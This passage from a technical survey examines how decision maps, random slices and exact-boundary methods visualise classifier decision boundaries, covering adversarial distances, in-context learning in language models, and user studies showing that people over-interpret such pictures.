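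Wang and Telea recommend DBM, SDBM and RBF because smooth surfaces are more predictable and produce maps that are easier to interpret. They judged the maps' suitability partly by whether the zones looked smooth, and they admit that testing the maps in real engineering tasks would give a stronger ranking. Smooth surfaces make a simple boundary less likely to look complicated, but SDBM's smooth surface missed the decision tree's second piece in both studies.

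Even on smooth maps, the exact position of a boundary is uncertain. With DBM and SDBM, the inputs changed fastest from pixel to pixel around the boundaries on the map, so a one-pixel line may span a large distance in the input space. None of the six methods deliberately places its surface near the classifier's true boundary.

Wang and Telea also tested whether the problem came from using only two dimensions, by letting DBM and SDBM compress each input to as many as 25 numbers instead of two. The reconstructions improved. Their intrinsic dimension rose at first but then levelled off, sooner for SDBM than for DBM. A three-dimensional display, which people could still view directly, would therefore not solve the problem.

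### Showing the distance to the true boundary

One remedy keeps the surface but adds information about what lies off it. Machado, Behrisch and Telea (2024), in *Exploring Classifiers with Differentiable Decision Boundary Maps*, colour each pixel by the distance from its input to the nearest true boundary, in any direction:

distance(p) = the smallest ‖Δx‖ for which f(P⁻¹(p) + Δx) ≠ f(P⁻¹(p)).

Finding the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is too slow, so the map uses estimates from DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a small change to the input that will change its label. DeepFool takes less than a second for a 300 × 300 map, whereas earlier methods, including those of Rodrigues and colleagues, were very slow. Because the change it finds does alter the label, the true distance can only be the same or smaller. A short distance on the map therefore reliably shows that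 the boundary is close, but a long one does not guarantee that it is far away.

Machado and colleagues tried this on a neural network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. The network was almost completely confident except right beside the boundaries on the map, so the interior of each zone looked equally safe. But the distance to the nearest true boundary varied widely within zones, and some zones were close to one throughout, much as on Rodrigues and colleagues' map of clothing.

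They also used the slope of the network's score for each digit to predict where wrong labels in the training data would do the most damage. After retraining, ten mislabelled images from an area predicted to be sensitive visibly changed the map, while 100 from an area predicted to be insensitive barely changed it. Retraining on the same data can also shift a network's boundaries, but the small change with 100 images suggests that this effect was minor here. They compared only one area of each kind and judged the changes by eye.

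Two further views show where the map is untrustworthy. One plots the distance to the nearest training image, and it revealed areas where the network was confident about inputs unlike any it had trained on. The other plots a more exact version of the gradient measure, based on the derivative of P⁻¹. Some of the areas with the highest values were next to boundaries, so the positions of those boundaries on the map could be misleading.

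These views give a supervisor more information about the space around the surface than any recolouring of the labels could. A single distance accounts for all 784 directions at once, though it does not show which direction leads to the boundary or what the zones beyond it look like. Machado and colleagues say their method marks distortions but does not correct them. It also requires a differentiable classifier, which rules out ordinary decision trees. They leave a controlled study of its usefulness to future work.

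### Letting the user move the surface

Loss-controlled inverse projection (*LCIP*; Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. An encoder network summarises the information that the projection discards about each input x in 16 numbers, z. A decoder network reconstructs x from z and the position of x on the plane. A third network learns to predict this position from z, while the encoder learns to make the prediction difficult. As a result, z mostly contains information that the position does not.

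For a pixel with no data, the software estimates z from nearby data points. This gives an ordinary fixed surface. To move it, the user selects a place on the map, the source, and a real input, the target. The input for a pixel p is then

decoder(p, z_p + α·K·Δz),

where Δz is the difference between the target's z and the source's. The user sets α with a slider. At zero the surface stays where it was, a positive value pulls it towards the target, and a negative value pushes it away. K is 1 at the source and falls towards 0 with distance on the map, so the surface moves most around the source.

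In a projection of MNIST, the position mainly determined which digit an image showed, while z determined the handwriting style. With a slanted "0" as the target, moving the slider made other digits slant too. A supervisor could use the slider to check whether a network's label for a "7" depends on its slant. A fixed map might never show that dependence.

Without user control, LCIP's surface had an intrinsic dimension of about two, like the others. When Wang and colleagues combined the inputs from 50 slider positions for one target, the dimension rose to about three in most areas. They expect more targets to add more dimensions, but did not measure this. Each map still shows a surface, so the supervisor has to compare several maps in sequence to see the extra dimension.

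The evidence that LCIP helps people understand classifiers is thin. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on decision maps with only one dataset, a synthetic one with three features and six classes. As expected, the map changed as the surface moved through new parts of the space. Their study with 15 participants, all students or researchers in visualization, used images of animal faces. When participants tried to tell generated faces from real ones, they were right only 39.67% of the time. All of them could make a dog smile, but they generally failed with a cat. None of the tasks involved predicting or judging a classifier's labels.

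The realistic faces are still encouraging, because a label for a plausible image is more informative than one for a smudge. However, the method used the internal codes of an existing image generator, which probably explains part of the realism. Wang and colleagues also say that users cannot easily tell in advance what z will control, and that the controls would be less intuitive for data that people cannot see, such as sound recordings.

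When there are three features, a user can explore much of the space around a source with one slider, but in the 13 or more dimensions of MNIST, the user has to choose which directions to explore. The choice of target can favour a conclusion, just as the choice of slice can. If a supervisor tries ten targets and the labels never change unexpectedly, that is evidence only about those ten directions from the chosen sources. The boundary may still be close in another direction.

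## Decision boundaries of deep networks and language models

A deep network's label for a photograph can change after an alteration too small for a person to see. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Where one exists, the boundary must run very close to the original photograph. Slices through the network's input space still usually show photographs well inside wide zones of a single colour, because the boundary is close in a few directions and far away in nearly all the others.

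### Why a random slice makes the boundary look far away

Take an input x with n features, and suppose that the nearest point of the boundary is at a distance d. Treat the boundary as flat, and let u be the direction, of length 1, that leads straight to it. A step v from x reaches the boundary when

u · v = d.

Now draw a slice through x along two random directions, p1 and p2, which have length 1 and are at right angles. The pixel at (a, b) stands for the input x + a·p1 + b·p2, so the boundary appears on the slice as the line

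a(u · p1) + b(u · p2) = d.

The distance from x to this line is

d / √((u · p1)² + (u · p2)²).

The squared components of u along n perpendicular directions add up to 1. In a random slice every direction is equally likely, so each squared component averages 1/n, and two of them average 2/n. The boundary on the slice is therefore typically at a distance of about

d / √(2/n) = d·√(n/2).

With two features, the slice is the whole space, and the formula correctly gives d. It gives 1.9d for the clinic's seven features, about 20d for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, and about 274d for the 150,528 features of a 224 × 224 colour image.

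Drawing more slices hardly helps. If an input has n dimensions and its true distance to the boundary is d, the chance that a random slice shows the boundary within a distance of td is (1 − 1/t²)^((n−2)/2). For an MNIST digit, about one slice in 50 shows the boundary within 10d, and about one in 8.5 million shows it within 5d.

Suppose pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and d = 1. A step of length 1, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.04, which is hard to notice. A step of length 20 changes each by about 0.7, which ruins the digit and pushes many pixels past black or white. In the larger colour image, the step to the nearest boundary changes each value by less than 0.003, which is less than one level on the usual 256-level scale. Reaching a boundary on a random slice again requires changing each value by about 0.7.

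Adversarial examples are therefore missing from ordinary slices even when every pixel has the correct label. Attackers use the network's gradients to find a direction close to u, rather than choosing one at random. Only a slice that contains u shows the boundary at its true distance. A decision map can also miss adversarial examples, because the surface it shows need not run along u.

### Slices through three photographs

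In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) chose slices that pass close to real data. They drew the plane through three CIFAR-10 photographs, x1, x2 and x3, using the directions x2 − x1 and x3 − x1. Points inside the triangle formed by the photographs are blends of all three.

Somepalli and colleagues had a good reason to avoid planes far from the data. When they drew planes through images made of random pixels, the zones were broad and almost featureless. A DenseNet labelled all such images "bird", while a vision transformer (ViT) labelled them "frog" or "automobile". The researchers regard this uniformity as inevitable, and prove that a network whose output changes slowly enough gives nearly the same output for most random images. But the proof guarantees little for a network with adversarial examples nearby, so it does not explain the uniform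 zones in such a network. If the probability of a label can go from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.5, the proof's lower bound on the share of random 32 × 32 colour images with an output within 0.1 of the median is below zero.

They compared two trained networks by calculating the share of points on a slice that both networks label the same. They averaged this over 500 sets of three photographs, with 2,500 points on each slice and five training runs per architecture. The table shows the agreement between runs of the same architecture that started from different random parameters. SGD and Adam are standard training algorithms, and SAM is an addition that favours solutions where small changes to the parameters do little harm.

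| Network | Test accuracy, SGD | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3% | 83.7% | 79.8% | 87.2% |
| VGG-19 | 93.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0% | 66.5% | 67.8% | 68.1% |
| ViT | 75.5% | 75.1% | 69.6% | 75.2% |

Two ResNet-18 networks that each classify 95.3% of the test photographs correctly can disagree on at most 9.4% of them, because at least one network must be wrong wherever they differ. On the slices, they disagreed at about 16% of the points. Training therefore determines the labels of photographs more consistently than the boundary between them. A supervisor who has inspected one network's boundary cannot assume it will look the same after retraining, even if the accuracy has not changed.

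Sarwate (2023), in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, uses the term churn for differences in predictions between networks from different training runs. The paper compares runs by the distribution of the networks' confidence, which doesn't require visual inspection. However, two networks could have the same distribution and be confident about different inputs.

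The differences between architectures were easy to see. On a slice through images of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird, the convolutional networks had similar zones. ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" zone that the convolutional networks lacked, and a fully connected network had much more fragmented zones. Somepalli and colleagues also found that when one network was trained on another's outputs, the two usually had more similar zones than if it had been trained normally. This supports the method, because networks that should be similar look similar on the slices.

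They conclude that ResNet-18 and ViT make similar predictions on test data but draw dramatically different boundaries. The accuracies in the table contradict the first half of that claim. If one network is 95% accurate and the other 75%, they must disagree on at least about a fifth of the test photographs. Some of the difference between their zones may arise because ViT learned the task less well. It is also hard to say which network is right about the slice, since a blend of an aeroplane, a frog and a bird has no correct label.

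### Fragments near the double-descent peak

As a network gets wider, its test error sometimes falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The error peaks at about the width where the network first becomes able to fit all its training data. Somepalli and colleagues reproduced this pattern with ResNet-18. They gave 20% of the training photographs wrong labels and varied a width parameter k from 1 to 64, the standard value. The test error had a minimum at k = 4 and peaked at k = 10.

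At the peak, the slices broke into chaotic fragments, even around correctly labelled photographs. By k = 20, most of the fragments had disappeared. The average number of separate pieces across 1,000 slices rose sharply near k = 10, and agreement between training runs fell. With clean labels, the number of pieces still had a small peak near k = 7, although the error had no pronounced peak.

The error may peak because the network has to create a pocket of the wrong label around each mislabelled photograph, and these pockets catch test photographs. If so, the pockets should shrink as the error falls again. To test this, the researchers measured the distance from 5,000 images to the edges of their zones in random directions. Beyond k = 10, the zones instead grew, including those around mislabelled photographs. The researchers therefore attribute the peak mainly to unstable fragments that the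 network did not need in order to fit its data.

These distances describe the size of a zone and don't show how easily someone could fool the network. In a random direction, a flat boundary is typically about √n times as far away as it is at its nearest point, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

For a supervisor, fragments that change from one training run to the next are a useful warning of instability, but smooth zones are much weaker evidence that the classifier works well. At k = 64 the slices were smooth, yet mislabelled photographs lay in the middle of zones with the wrong label.

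### Connected zones and curved boundaries

A zone that appears in several pieces on a slice or a decision map may really be a single piece. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) without trying to draw the whole boundary, and published a later version as *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (2018).

Their algorithm looks for a path between two inputs with the same label. It first tries a straight line. If the line leaves the zone, the algorithm takes the midpoint, moves it by the smallest change that gives it the right label, and repeats the procedure on each half. They applied this to CaffeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 pairs of each of these kinds:

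- two photographs with the same label
- a photograph and a differently labelled photograph, altered slightly to get the first one's label
- a photograph and random noise, altered in the same way

The algorithm found a path for all 1,000 pairs, so at most about 0.3% of pairs of that kind could be unconnected, at 95% confidence. The test could still miss a small isolated pocket that contained none of the sampled inputs. A connected zone can also include meaningless inputs, since a path can lead from a photograph of a puma to noise that the network also labels "puma".

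The zones were connected but not convex. A random blend of two photographs from a zone stayed inside it about 80% of the time, while a blend of five or more usually did not. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for ships. Of the straight lines between correctly classified ship images, 89% stayed in the "ship" zone, and sequences of lines that stayed inside connected every pair. The paper infers that the zone is star-shaped, but these results do not establish that any single point can be joined to every other point in the zone by a straight line that stays inside it.

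*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (2018) cites a theorem that a network's decision regions must be connected if no layer is wider than the one before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous, always increases and takes every real value. Such a network cannot represent a class that consists of two separate pieces, so connectedness may be a limitation of the network rather than something it learned from the data.

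Fawzi and colleagues also measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in only a few. In those few, it tended to bend towards the photograph, so a random slice may meet the boundary sooner than the formula for a flat boundary predicts. The curvature has the opposite sign when measured from an image that has just crossed the boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect small adversarial changes.

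Many of the curved directions were the same for different photographs. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 of these shared directions and measured how much of various changes to an image lay within them. A value of 1 means the change lies entirely within the 200 directions. LeNet and NiN are small convolutional networks.

| Change to the image | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
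| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise agrees with the reasoning behind the slice formula. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 features, so the projection of a random unit vector onto the space spanned by any 200 perpendicular directions should have a length of about √(200/3,072) = 0.255.

The last row applies to slices through three photographs, because these slices run entirely along differences between photographs. In these networks, such differences contained even less of the sensitive directions than random noise did. If larger networks are similar, slices through photographs are a reasonable way to see how a network separates its classes, but they are particularly poor at showing how easily someone could fool it.

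### Exact boundaries on a chosen plane

Plotting an ordinary slice involves running the network once per pixel, so the plot can miss a pocket that falls between the tested points. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by computing the boundary itself. It works for networks built from piecewise linear parts, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

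Consider a small network that labels an input positive when

max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) − 1 > 0.

Where both features are positive, the boundary is x1 + x2 = 1. Where only x1 is positive, it is x1 = 1, and where only x2 is positive, it is x2 = 1. Where neither is positive, the score is always −1, so there is no boundary. The boundary is therefore one diagonal segment and two rays, and finding it requires no grid.

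SplineCam does the same for large networks on a two-dimensional polygon that the user chooses. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line, and these lines divide the polygon into regions. Within each region the first layer is a linear function, so the software can calculate where the second layer's neurons switch and divide the region further. After the last layer, it draws the decision boundary as a straight segment in each region that the boundary crosses.

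The number of linear regions, in each of which the network follows one linear formula, depends heavily on the architecture. On the same slice for MNIST, a fully connected network with 44,860 parameters had 318 regions, while a convolutional network with 39,780 parameters had 8,814. The predicted label stays the same across most of the lines between regions, so a viewer who took them all for decision boundaries would greatly overestimate how often it changes.

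The method also produces images that lie exactly on the boundary, which people may find easier to judge than a line. For a network trained on clothing, the images between "top" and "trouser" had features of both. For a network trained on digits, some of the images between "2" and "3" clearly looked like a 3, so Humayun and colleagues suspect that the boundary is in the wrong place there. These images are combinations of the examples that define the plane, so they show only a small part of the boundary between two classes.

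In another test, they followed the boundary between two cat breeds as a network trained. The boundary barely moved between 50 and 100 passes through the training data, but by 150 passes it had shifted abruptly. On one of the two slices it had left the frame, leaving only one colour.

Humayun and colleagues found that the number and size of the regions varied little between slices at different angles, and suggest that one slice may be enough to describe them. However, the distance to the boundary measured on a random slice can be hundreds of times the true distance.

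Exact computation has practical limits too. For VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, the software took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. For the tests on VGG networks, a pooling layer was replaced with a simpler one, so the results are exact for the modified networks. The method doesn't cover standard transformers, because they use smooth functions and multiply learned quantities together. The user also still has to choose which plane to inspect, even when the calculation is exact.

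### Boundaries drawn in the last layer

Some pictures show the boundary among the features that the network computes just before its final decision. If z is the list of these features, the score for label k is usually w_k · z + b_k. Labels j and k tie where

(w_j − w_k) · z + (b_j − b_k) = 0.

In the last layer's feature space, the boundary between two classes is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface if there are more. The boundary can still be complicated in the input space, because the earlier layers produce all of its curvature.

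In *Robust Image Classification Using A Low-Pass Activation Function and DCT Augmentation*, Hossain, Teng and colleagues (2020) plotted the decision boundaries of an MNIST classifier. They added a layer with only two neurons near the end of a convolutional network, so that the network itself reduced every digit to a point on a plane. It still labelled about 99% of the test digits correctly. They removed the earlier layers, fed positions on the plane to the rest of the network, and recorded where the label changed. The boundaries were straight lines that extended to infinity.

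The picture is exact, but it doesn't show how the network maps inputs to their positions. Suppose one network turns an input value x into the feature z = 50x, another turns it into z = 2x, and both change their label at z = 0. In the first network, an input at z = 5 looks far from the boundary, but changing x by 0.1 is enough to reach it. In the second, an input at z = 1 looks closer, but x has to change by 0.5. Comparing the two pictures would therefore wrongly suggest that the first input is safer.

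A point's position in such a picture is also a poor guide to how much to trust its label. When Hossain and colleagues added increasing noise to an image of a "2", its point drifted out of the correct zone and far into another. The network's scores became more extreme as points moved away from the data, so the network could mislabel a badly corrupted digit with high confidence. A viewer who took distance from the boundary as a sign of safety would trust these wrong labels.

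Most networks have hundreds of features in the last layer, so drawing them requires a projection, which has the same problems as projecting the original data. Using a two-neuron layer avoids the projection but changes the network. Hossain and colleagues note that such narrow layers are rare in complex tasks, and the high accuracy they kept on MNIST may not be possible elsewhere.

### Language models that label points

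Large language models can classify inputs without any training on the task, through in-context learning. The user writes some labelled examples in the prompt, followed by a new input, and the model continues the text with a label. If the inputs have only two features, a plot can again show the complete boundary, even though the model has billions of parameters.

Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, gave models pairs of numbers, such as 64 and 24, with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". They then asked for the label of each point on a 50 × 50 grid, using one query per point, or 2,500 per picture. The true boundary was a straight line, a circle or a curve between two interlocking half-moons. They tested open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

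With 128 examples in the prompt, every model had ragged, fragmented decision regions, even when a straight line could separate the two classes. An SVM and other standard classifiers had much simpler boundaries on this task. Larger models were generally more accurate but did not have smoother boundaries. Increasing the number of prompt examples from 8 to 256 did not remove the fragments.

Test accuracy gave little sign of the problem visible in the picture. It rose with the number of examples, and the rise for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B was similar to that for an SVM and a small neural network. But the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the space around those clusters. There were also only 100 test points, so a pocket that contains 1% of typical inputs would contain none of them about 37% of the time.

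Some of the raggedness may come from near-ties, where the model gives both labels a probability of about one half. Zhao and colleagues ran the open models at reduced numerical precision to save computing power. When they reduced the precision of Llama-2-7B further, from 8 bits to 4, labels changed mainly at near-ties. A map of the probabilities can distinguish these areas from pockets where the model is confidently wrong. For GPT-4o, they used the generated label instead of comparing probabilities, so any randomness in its answers would also appear as speckles.

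Language models process numbers as text, which may also make their decision boundaries less smooth. The pairs (39, 50) and (40, 50) are neighbours on the plane, but the model receives them as different pieces of text. Retraining Llama-3-8B on 1,000 artificial classification tasks smoothed its boundaries when the retraining changed either the layer that converts text into vectors or the attention layers that combine information across the prompt. Changing only the output layer helped less. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since changing the earlier layers could help for other reasons.

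Retraining on straight-line tasks alone also produced smoother boundaries on circles, half-moons and tasks with three or four classes. Retraining on just the 128 examples from one prompt did not help. Zhao and colleagues also got smoother boundaries without retraining, by repeatedly adding labelled examples where the model was least certain. The labels came from an accurate logistic regression, which a user with a real task would not normally have.

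Each picture covers the whole plane, but only for one prompt. Shuffling the same 32 examples changed the boundary of Llama-3-8B. Swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" also changed predictions, although the names should not have mattered to the task. There are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to order 32 examples, so each picture represents only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

### What the pictures imply about text

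Zhao and colleagues tried to extend their result to six text tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They converted each text into a list of numbers, used t-SNE to reduce the list to two coordinates, and put only the coordinates in the prompt. Llama-3-8B again had ragged zones, but because it received none of the text, this is further evidence about how it labels pairs of numbers, not sentences. The true classes may also overlap in the t-SNE layout, in which case a ragged boundary could be partly correct.

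A grid of real sentences could not replace the grid of numbers, because there is usually no sentence halfway between two others, whereas a network can at least take a blend of two photographs as input. A sentence's wording can be changed slightly, but such changes do not form a plane, and a person has to decide which ones should not change the label.

The effects of example order and label names are more likely to carry over to text tasks, because prompts for those tasks also contain ordered examples and label names. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which the order of examples affected performance. Dickson's newsletter article *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think* (2025), which reports on a study by Microsoft and the University of York, offers second-hand support, describing in-context learning as real but brittle.

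Assuming that the pictures describe current models is risky, because the newest model Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, is several generations old. Newer models may have smoother boundaries on these tasks, but greater capability alone is no reason to assume so, since size did not predict smoothness among the models tested. Repeating the experiment on a current model would take only 2,500 short queries per picture.

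For text, supervisors can test directly, without a picture, how much the labels depend on the prompt. Suppose a supervisor runs 200 real emails through ten different orderings of the same prompt examples, and 30 of the emails get more than one label. The labels of those 30 emails, 15% of the total, depend on the arbitrary order of the examples, and the supervisor knows which emails to read.

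## What people conclude from pictures of a boundary

A supervisor can read an exact picture of a decision boundary correctly and still form a false belief about the classifier. In their diabetes experiment, Xuan and colleagues tested how well people read a slice and how often they drew conclusions it could not support.

### Four explanations of one model

The researchers recruited 200 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Of these, 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine learning and about 70% had no background in science or engineering, so the results are better evidence about patients than about engineers.

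The logistic regression went to 101 participants and a decision tree to the other 99. Both models came from the same diabetes data, but the tree used only three of the seven features. Each participant saw four explanations of their model in random order:

- a slice through two of the features, based on one person's data
- a bar chart of feature importance, which shows how heavily the model relies on each feature overall
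- a counterfactual, a sentence naming values of glucose and BMI that would have given the person a low-risk result
- the model itself, as an equation with a table of weights or as a tree diagram

Each explanation was about a different person and a supposedly different disease, so that participants could not use what they learned from one explanation on the next. Their scores did not improve as they went along.

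Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the slice, this might be that raising the person's glucose to 150 and BMI to 40 would change the result from low to high risk. The other statement for the slice was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven factors in this person's result. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The explanation stayed on the screen throughout.

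Xuan and colleagues chose simple models so that every explanation would be exactly right. Any false belief must therefore have come from how people interpreted the explanations or the statements. Decision maps can have the wrong colours, which would add further errors.

### Why a slice cannot rank the features

The clinic's three-feature classifier shows why "cannot infer" is the right answer. Its score is

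0.04 × glucose + 0.10 × BMI + 0.03 × age − 9.5.

Suppose that a second classifier gives age ten times as much weight:

0.04 × glucose + 0.10 × BMI + 0.30 × age − 23.

For a 50-year-old, the last two terms add up to −8 in both formulas, so the two slices through glucose and BMI are identical. But for a 60-year-old, the glucose threshold is lower than for a 50-year-old by 7.5 milligrams with the first classifier and 75 with the second. The slice doesn't show this difference because the slope of its line depends only on the relative weight of glucose and BMI.

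### What participants got right and wrong

The table gives the share of correct answers for each explanation.

| Explanation | Statement it could settle | Statement it could not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Slice | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The figures marked "about" are estimated from a regression by Xuan and colleagues, who show those results only in a chart. The regression gives the differences between explanations, apparently in log-odds. For the statement the explanation could not settle, the slice is 0.69 below the counterfactual. The counterfactual's 39% equals log-odds of ln(0.39/0.61) = −0.45, so the slice has log-odds of −1.14, or about 24%. The same method reproduces the published percentages in the middle column to within one percentage point.

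People read the slice better than any other explanation. But about three quarters of them judged the statement about influence true or false when they had no basis for either answer. Random guessing among the three answers would have been right a third of the time. According to Xuan and colleagues, participants tended to assume that the two plotted features were the most important, even though the researchers had told them that the slice kept the other features constant and the statement mentioned all seven factors.

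Participants were reluctant to choose "cannot infer". It was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but they chose it only 1.9 times on average. They could also hardly tell when it was right. Taken with the estimates in the table, this average means that they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong.

The harm done by assuming that the plotted features matter most depends on how those features were chosen. Xuan and colleagues picked them at random from those that the model used. Glucose was the most important feature in the logistic regression, so some participants may have been partly right by luck. The assumption would be correct if a tool always plotted the two most important features, but a supervisor who doesn't know how a tool picks its axes cannot rely on that.

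### Whether readable pictures mislead more

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understood best were also the most misleading, but the evidence on slices is mixed. The fairest comparison is between the slice and the counterfactual, because participants judged the same statement about BMI and glucose after both. They were right about 24% of the time after the slice and 39% after the counterfactual, a statistically significant difference. However, they did not do significantly worse after the slice than after seeing the model itself, and they judged different statements in those two cases. Participants also found the importance chart harder to read than the slice, yet they probably over-interpreted the chart at least as often.

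Confusion might explain the counterfactual's better result. Someone who doesn't understand an explanation may choose "cannot infer" for that reason, and get credit for recognising the explanation's limits. Only 53% of participants were correct about the statement that could be judged from the counterfactual, so many were probably unsure what the counterfactual meant. A future experiment could separate confusion from recognition of those limits by offering "I don't know" as a fourth answer.

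The trade-off also disappears when we compare people instead of explanations. Participants who did well on statements that could be settled from the explanations were about as good at recognising statements that could not be as participants who did badly. Skill at reading explanations therefore made people neither more nor less likely to over-interpret them.

People's odds of recognising what an explanation left out were about 38% higher for the logistic regression than for the decision tree. Xuan and colleagues suggest that people over-interpret explanations more when the model seems easy to understand. For the slice, another possible reason is that the tree used only three features, which made it more reasonable to guess that the two on the axes mattered most.

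### Confidence

Across all four explanations, participants answered correctly about 64% of the time on statements the explanations could settle and about 28% of the time on the others. Their average confidence fell much less, from 72 to 67. They seem to have noticed that some statements were harder, but not that the explanations gave them no grounds for an answer.

When the slice contained the answer, participants who read it correctly were significantly more confident than those who misread it. On the statement about influence, confidence did not differ significantly between those who answered correctly and those who didn't. A supervisor who feels sure about a conclusion from a slice therefore can't take that feeling as evidence that the slice supports it. With the importance chart and the model itself, participants who gave the wrong answer to the statement that could not be settled were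 significantly more confident than those who gave the right one.

Participants also rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how easy each explanation was to understand and whether it was detailed enough. The slice was rated easiest to understand, 2.3 points above the model itself. It also scored 0.6 points higher than the model on having enough detail, although the model contains everything in the slice and much more. Whether people feel an explanation is detailed enough apparently depends more on how easily they can read it than on how much it contains.

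### How far the results extend

The slices in this experiment were about as easy to read as such pictures get. A logistic regression has a straight boundary on a slice, and a small decision tree has a few horizontal and vertical edges. Participants did not have to interpret islands, fragmented zones or curved surfaces through hundreds of dimensions, so the 85% figure is probably optimistic for the decision maps and deep-network slices described earlier.

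The experiment tested only some of the abilities that a supervisor needs. Participants could judge the first statement by locating a point on the slice, so their success shows that they could read the slice. It does not show that they could predict the label of someone with a different age or insulin level. They did not have to find the classifier's errors, because Xuan and colleagues used only cases that the model had labelled correctly. Each participant judged only one statement about something the slice left out, and that statement was about influence. People may be better or worse at recognising that a slice through one patient's data might not apply to another patient.

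Only seven participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, too few to show whether training helps. On the four statements that the explanations could not settle, participants averaged about 0.17 more correct answers for each step up in education, such as from a bachelor's to a graduate degree, while a technical background had no significant effect. Participants who scored higher on a test of reading graphs did slightly worse on the statements that the explanations could settle.

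The pictures were also static. With an interactive tool such as Sohns and colleagues' slices, a user could select patients of different ages and see the boundary move, which might correct the belief that only the plotted features matter. But the user would have to think of doing this, and someone satisfied with the first slice has little reason to look at another.

### Pairing a slice with a second explanation

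In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation, chosen to supply the information that people are likely to invent. They doubt that warnings are enough, because a list of everything a picture leaves out would overwhelm the reader. They also argue that people who explore a model freely may not learn what they need.

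Their framework measures what a second explanation Y adds to a first explanation X as

H(Y) − I(X; Y),

where H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y and I(X; Y) is the amount that the two share. The overlap should be small, so that Y is not redundant, but not zero, because people need something in common to connect the two. For a slice, they suggest adding a chart of how much each feature contributed to the same person's result. They plan to test the framework with users in future work.

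The two classifiers with identical slices show that this pairing can fail. Suppose the average patient is 50 and the chart uses Shapley values, which for a linear score equal the weight times the difference from the average. Age then contributes zero to a 50-year-old's score under both classifiers, so the charts are identical, just as the slices are. Neither the charts nor the slices show that age matters ten times as much in the second classifier, but a chart of overall feature importance would.

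In the original experiment, people drew wrong conclusions from that chart about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. A slice shows the direction of the effect for two of the features, at least for one patient, so each explanation might correct misreadings of the other. People might also over-interpret both.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Three other studies measured how well people could predict a model's outputs or anticipate its errors. None of them tested pictures of decision boundaries, so they are only indirect evidence about whether such pictures help a supervisor.

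The largest of these studies, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The model was a linear regression, not a classifier, and predicted the prices of New York apartments. Each participant saw a version that used either two or eight features, with its internal workings either visible ("clear") or hidden ("black box"). Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed, and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

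In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last two were unusual (one had three bathrooms in 726 square feet), and the model badly mispriced them.

As expected, people who saw the clear model with two features were better at predicting the model's output. But they did not follow the model significantly more closely when its advice was good. People who saw a clear model were also worse at correcting its large mistakes than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with lower prices closer to the US median, had similar results.

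The disadvantage did not appear in the third experiment, where participants estimated each price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that details of the model had distracted people from the unusual apartments, or that they had stuck too closely to their own guesses of what the model would predict. In the fourth experiment, they removed the guessing step and showed some participants a message pointing out the unusual apartments. People who saw a clear model without this message were again worse at correcting the mistakes, but the difference disappeared with the message.

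A drawing of a boundary could plausibly distract people in the same way. On the clinic's graph paper, a patient with an impossible combination of test results looks like any other dot, and a supervisor busy working out which side of the line it is on may not ask whether the measurements make sense. The third and fourth experiments suggest that supervisors could judge a case before looking at the picture and that software could mark unusual inputs, though no one has tried either precaution with boundary pictures here. The views described earlier that show how far each pixel's input is from the nearest training example already provide some of the information the software would need.

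### Learning where a classifier errs

A supervisor deciding when to overrule a classifier needs to know which inputs it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between inputs a model labels correctly and those it mislabels, and they warn against confusing this with the decision boundary.

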